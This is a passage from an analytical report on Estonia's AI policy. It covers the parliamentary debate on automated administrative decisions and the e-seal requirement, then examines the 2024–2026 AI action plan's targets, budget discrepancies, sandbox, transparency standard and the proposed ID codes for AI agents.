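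The University of Tartu's law faculty was less satisfied. It told the ministry in a letter of 6 February 2026 that the draft would significantly affect fundamental rights and that the explanatory memorandum had not given them enough attention (Tartu Ülikooli õigusteaduskond, *Arvamus eelnõule “Haldusmenetluse seaduse ja avaliku teabe seaduse muutmise seadus”*, 2026). The faculty sent the letter late because the consultation had fallen in the university's exam period.

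The main dispute in parliament was about which decisions a computer should be allowed to make. The law often gives officials discretion to choose between several lawful outcomes. It also uses terms that need interpretation, such as "good reason" or "public interest". The bill originally allowed automation in both cases only if a special law permitted it. Illimar Pärnamägi of the Ministry of Justice and Digital Affairs considered this too strict, according to the minutes of the constitutional committee (Riigikogu põhiseaduskomisjon, 2026). Vague terms are common in legislation, and Pärnamägi argued that they could block automation even where it would work.

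The committee agreed, by six votes to none with one abstention, to keep the restriction on automation only for discretionary decisions. The Isamaa party had proposed a ban on automating both discretionary decisions and the interpretation of vague terms, which the committee rejected by six votes to one.

The ministry's version is more practical, but it leaves a gap. Deciding whether someone had a "good reason" for missing a deadline can require as much judgement as choosing between two lawful outcomes, yet only the second now needs permission in a special law. The right to be heard by a person offers some protection if people know about it and use it. The restriction on discretion will probably matter more for AI than for ordinary software, because agencies have the most reason to use a learning system where fixed rules are not enough. In those cases parliament still has to decide, field by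 field, whether to allow this in a special law.

The Supreme Court raised a more technical concern about how people could prove when an automated decision had been made. Ivo Pilving, the head of its administrative law chamber, attended the hearing on 2 June, according to the Riigikogu põhiseaduskomisjon's *PÕSK protokoll nr 170* (2026). The court wanted the law to require an e-seal, an electronic stamp that shows which institution issued a document and protects it against later changes. In many systems, a decision first exists only as a database entry, and the system adds the seal when someone downloads it as a document. The time on the seal may therefore be later than the decision, which could cause confusion if the law had changed in between.

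The ministry replied that every decision must already be dated and that falsifying the date is a crime. It also worried that a stricter rule would force agencies to rebuild their systems, although nobody had studied how much work this would involve. The committee settled on a compromise that requires an e-seal on automated decisions unless the law allows the agency to notify the person informally.

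## The successor plan for 2024–2026

The Ministry of Economic Affairs and Communications sent out a draft of the successor plan on 19 February 2024, seven weeks after the 2022–2023 plan ended. Its covering letter, *Andmete ja tehisintellekti valge raamat ning tehisintellekti ja andmete tegevuskavad* (2024), went to universities, science parks, business groups and the Estonian Human Rights Centre, among others.

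The letter covered the AI plan and two other documents. The Ministry of Economic Affairs and Communications' *Andmete ja tehisintellekti valge raamat 2024-2030* (2024), a White Paper on data and AI, sets goals up to 2030 that the AI plan is meant to help the state reach. *Andmete tegevuskava 2024* (2024), a data action plan for 2024–2025, took over most of the 2022–2023 plan's work on open data and data management.

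The text of the AI plan on the ministry's website has no adoption date and closely follows the February draft. The plan was in force by the end of 2024, when the National Audit Office of Estonia treated it as current. It is Estonia's national strategy under the EU's coordinated plan on AI.

### How the ministry prepared the plan

The Ministry of Economic Affairs and Communications again led the drafting, with the justice and education ministries, the Government Office and the IT industry's trade association. The Institute of the Estonian Language also took part, which probably helps explain why language technology now has its own chapter.

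During the drafting, a total of 2,150 residents answered two surveys about their hopes and fears concerning AI and their use of machine translation. The ministry also interviewed 220 specialists and other interested people from universities, public bodies and companies. The published plan contains no survey results, so readers cannot tell whether public opinion changed anything in it.

The ministry promised closer reporting than before, which was sensible because reports on the earlier plans were missing. The steering group was to receive an overview twice a year, and the ministry was to keep the results for each indicator up to date on its website. It also promised the public a report at least once a year and a full analysis after the plan ended.

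### What stayed and what changed

The successor plan kept the chapters on the public sector, companies, research and skills, and law. According to the auditors, the first plan had mainly built the basic capacity to use AI, while the new one aimed for a more efficient state and online services that are easier to use. Every ministry was to name a person responsible for AI by the end of 2025. By the end of 2026, at least 70 public bodies were to write and carry out a plan for using AI. A new competence centre was to bring together public bodies, companies and researchers and give agencies practical help.

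**Language technology** received its own chapter partly because of generative AI. Large language models handle Estonian less efficiently than bigger languages, so using them in Estonian costs more. The ministry saw a critical gap in the lack of an Estonian foundation model, a large general model that developers can adapt to many tasks. The Institute of the Estonian Language was to lead work on a model suited to the country's language and culture, and to share Estonian data with European groups that build open models. Sharing data may be the cheaper way to get good Estonian from AI.

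The institute's more practical tasks included extending a state translation service, whose first version was ready by the end of 2023, and developing an automatic proofreader and a tool that writes meeting minutes. It was also to collect data for speech and sign-language tools because Estonia, the ministry admitted, was far behind other countries in making technology accessible to disabled people.

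The chapter on high-performance computing covers access to powerful computers. Estonia's 1% share of the LUMI supercomputer is equivalent to about 194 graphics processors running all year, which is useful for adapting a model but modest for training a large one from scratch. The ministry expected Estonian users to need the whole share in 2024–2027. It also noted that data protection rules limit what they can run there, so LUMI cannot fully replace computing capacity in the Government Cloud. The chapter names four indicators, such as the number of users, but gives no baselines or targets.

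The ministry saw risks both in relying on commercial language models and in avoiding them. If the state let large providers build everything, it could lose the ability to develop its own systems and have little control over prices. But cautious rules could keep agencies from using commercial products that worked well. The plan therefore combined work on an Estonian model with advice for officials on using existing models lawfully. It also included training for teachers, AI tools for schools and a language model for Bürokratt.

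### The targets for 2026

The table below lists the main targets. The 5.2% figure for companies is the 2023 survey result that the ministry cites in the plan.

| Area | Indicator | End of 2023 | Target for end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public sector | AI solutions applied in public bodies | 130 | 300 |
| Public sector | Institutions using AI | 60 | 85 |
| Companies | Share of companies using AI | 5.2% | 26% |
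| Trustworthy AI | Public algorithms described under a transparency standard | 0 | 60 |
| Trustworthy AI | Projects supported through the AI sandbox | 4 | 25 |
| Language technology | Estonian text collected | 4 billion words | 15 billion words |
| Language technology | Institutions using the state translation service | 0 | 20 |
| Language technology | Institutions using speech recognition | 3 | 30 |

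To reach 300 solutions, public bodies had to add about 57 a year, more than twice the earlier rate of 25. The number of institutions was to grow by about eight a year, down from ten under the 2022–2023 plan, so the average institution would go from about two solutions to three and a half. This makes sense if experienced agencies can build a second or third system more easily than a newcomer can build its first. But the baseline of 130 includes finished trials and systems that agencies had switched off. If the ministry now counts only systems in use, the increase needed is much larger than 170.

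The target for companies was the most ambitious. Their use of AI had to rise fivefold in three years and exceed the 2023 level of Denmark, then the EU leader with 23.8%. The ministry's goal for 2030 is for 75% of Estonian companies to use AI. This is far harder than the EU's own 75% goal for 2030, which a company meets by using any one of AI, cloud services or big data. According to the ministry, 56% of Estonian companies already used cloud services, so the EU goal was within reach without much growth in AI.

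State programmes could directly account for only a small part of this growth. AIRE planned 200 digital maturity assessments and 38 demonstration projects, and Tehnopol was to support 15 pilots. AIRE's training target fell from 450 employees over two years to 220 over three, about a third of the earlier yearly rate, although AIRE also planned to reach 455 people through online seminars.

The ministry had two related targets for language data. The Institute of the Estonian Language was to collect 15 billion words, while a smaller body of high-quality text was to grow from 2.6 billion words to seven billion. Because much collected text is repetitive or badly written, the institute could reach the first target and still miss the second. Elsewhere in the plan, however, the ministry describes the full 15 billion words as a "high-quality" package, due by the end of 2025.

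### The budget

The ministry budgeted at least €85 million for the plan over three years, or about €28 million a year. This is nearly three times the yearly budget of the 2022–2023 plan, though part of the increase may come from counting more kinds of spending.

The largest budget lines are below. Where the ministry gives a yearly amount, the table shows the total for three years.

| Budget line | Amount | Kind of spending |
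|---|---|---|
| Funding for AI projects in public bodies | €12 million | AI |
| AI competence centre | €9.8 million | AI |
| AI plans in at least 70 public bodies, and the work in them | €9.7 million | AI |
| Centre of excellence for trustworthy AI | €7.5 million | AI research and skills |
| Updating vocational IT courses | €6 million | General education |
| Bürokratt | €5.8 million | AI |
| Training more IT specialists | €5.25 million | General education |
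| Estonian language technology programme | €4.8 million | Language research |
| Giving people more control over their data | €4.2 million | Data management |
| Data network for education and research | €3.9 million | General research |

Four budget lines, totalling €13.7 million, pay for general IT education: the two in the table, IT modules for other subjects and training for company managers. AI is only one of the topics these courses cover. Another €8.7 million pays for the academic data network, basic scientific computing and Estonia's share of the running costs of the EU's supercomputing partnership. Together, these general items make up almost a quarter of all the amounts listed in the plan.

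The €6 million for vocational education is particularly hard to assign to 2024–2026 because it covers the whole activity, including teaching materials, until August 2029. The ministry wrote that the budget contained only money already available, but its €804,000 line for accessibility tools is explicitly a funding need that existing programmes covered only in part.

The only amount in the business chapter is €160,000 for an analysis of how tax breaks and grants could encourage investment in AI. The chapter lists AIRE's and Tehnopol's activities without totals, so the €85 million leaves out most of the state's direct support for AI in companies.

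### Why the totals differ

The National Audit Office of Estonia puts the plan's AI funding for 2024–2026 lower, at just over €60 million, compared with €243 million for digital government as a whole. Of the €60 million, €12 million goes directly to creating AI solutions, the same amount as the budget line for projects in public bodies. The rest supports AI indirectly, for example through education, research and computing.

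The auditors cite the plan itself as their source, but the two versions of it do not explain the gap. The February 2024 draft by the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Communications and the text on the ministry's website both have a total of €85 million, and their main budget lines are the same.

The ministry's figure of "at least €85 million" is easier to reconstruct. The amounts in the plan add up to €84.9 million if the four yearly amounts are each counted once, and to €93.9 million if they are counted for all three years. The ministry may have counted them once, in which case its figure is correct as a minimum but about €9 million too low.

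The auditors may have reached their total by defining AI spending more narrowly. Without general IT education and the measures on personal data management, the €84.9 million falls to €63.7 million. But excluding other combinations of items would give a similar total, and the auditors list education among the activities they counted, so this explanation is only a guess. The €12 million is the safer figure for money spent directly on building AI for the state, since both sources support it.

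It is a small sum for the target. Split across all 170 additional solutions, it would provide about €70,000 each, enough for a trial or a simple tool but not for a large system. Agencies could also draw on their own budgets and on the money for carrying out their AI plans. Still, seven organisations in the auditors' survey said a lack of money and skills had kept planned AI solutions from going into development.

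The ministry listed no money for two of the headline targets, the transparency standard and the sandbox, and the budget for a third, the 15 billion words of Estonian text, was still to be decided. Officials may have been able to do the first two as part of their normal work. Collecting and cleaning billions of words is harder without dedicated funding, especially when publishers or other owners hold rights to the text.

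### Progress under a new ministry

Responsibility for the plan moved to another minister during its first year. After a change of government, the prime minister issued an order on 15 August 2024 making the minister of justice and digital affairs responsible for digital policy, according to the Ministry of Justice and Digital Affairs' *Digiühiskonna programm 2025–2028* (2026). The staff and budget area moved to that ministry from the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Communications on 1 January 2025.

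The practical advantage of the move was that one minister became responsible for the EU's AI Act, the sandbox and the transparency standard, which the two ministries had previously shared. The disadvantage was that digital policy became more separate from economic policy, even though the plan's most ambitious target concerned companies.

At the end of the successor plan's first year, only 11 of the 48 organisations in the auditors' survey had a strategy or plan for AI. The successor plan called for 70 across the public sector two years later. The survey did not cover every public body, so the true number may have been higher. The auditors also found no significant progress on data quality, although the state had issued guidelines and held training courses, and several organisations had appointed data managers.

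The state also missed the plan's early deadlines for the Government Cloud roadmap, Bürokratt's network and the bill on automated decisions.

The AI Act applies directly in Estonia, but the state has to decide who enforces it. The ministry planned to have the necessary legal changes in place by the third quarter of 2025. The changes were to name the authorities that supervise AI systems and check their conformity, and to set out how those authorities handle violations and penalties. When the auditors wrote their overview, Estonia had no separate national rules on AI but planned to draw them up soon.

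The ministry expected the Act's common rules to give companies legal certainty and increase trust in AI. It also feared that the cost of compliance would fall hardest on small and new companies, and that strict rules could drive developers and researchers abroad.

**The AI sandbox** is a service in which experts help a public body or company check an AI system's accuracy, quality and risks before it goes into wide use. They can also let people try the system under controlled conditions. An earlier version had supported four projects by the end of 2023. A new version that met the AI Act's requirements was to open in the first half of 2025, run by an institution that the ministry would choose.

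The sandbox depends partly on the Data Protection Inspectorate, the regulator that enforces privacy law, for advice on personal data. The ministry complained in the plan that the inspectorate often acted as a punisher rather than a partner. An agency with doubts about its project might hesitate to show it to a regulator that could later penalise the agency. Clear rules on what the inspectorate may do with information from the sandbox would probably help more than extra staff.

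**The transparency standard** is a shared format for public bodies to describe what each of their algorithms is for, how it works and other important facts about it. The ministry saw the United Kingdom as a possible partner. The ministry was to have the standard ready by mid-2024 and then study whether the law should require its use.

The form that public bodies had to fill in by 14 February 2025 appears to put this standard into practice, though probably later than planned. The ministry said it aimed to cover most public algorithms that support decisions, but its target of 60 descriptions is only a fifth of the 300 AI solutions planned for 2026. The target could still meet that aim if most of the 300 solutions do other work, such as transcribing speech.

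In November 2026, the ministry rated AI applications, giving officials more specific advice on generative AI. It advised Estonian institutions, companies and individuals never to use three of them, according to Äripäev's *Ministeerium* (2026). Silver Traat, RIA's head of AI and innovation, said Bürokratt's yellow rating did not mean it was unsafe or forbidden. Officials can follow such ratings more easily than general guidance, but the ministry will have to update them often because the products change quickly.

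In November 2026 the government also approved the creation of an identifying code for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a person's behalf, as Деловые ведомости's *Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов, вызвавшее критику* (2026) reported. The code is meant to show whether a person or their agent performed an action, and to link the agent to a specific human. The proposal drew criticism. It had been public since at least June, when Euronews published *Estonia creates AI ‘ID codes’ to govern autonomous agents* (2026).

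The successor plan contains no measure for such agents. The closest is an €85,000 study of a "digital twin", through which people could set their preferences for public services and decide how far the state should provide those services automatically.
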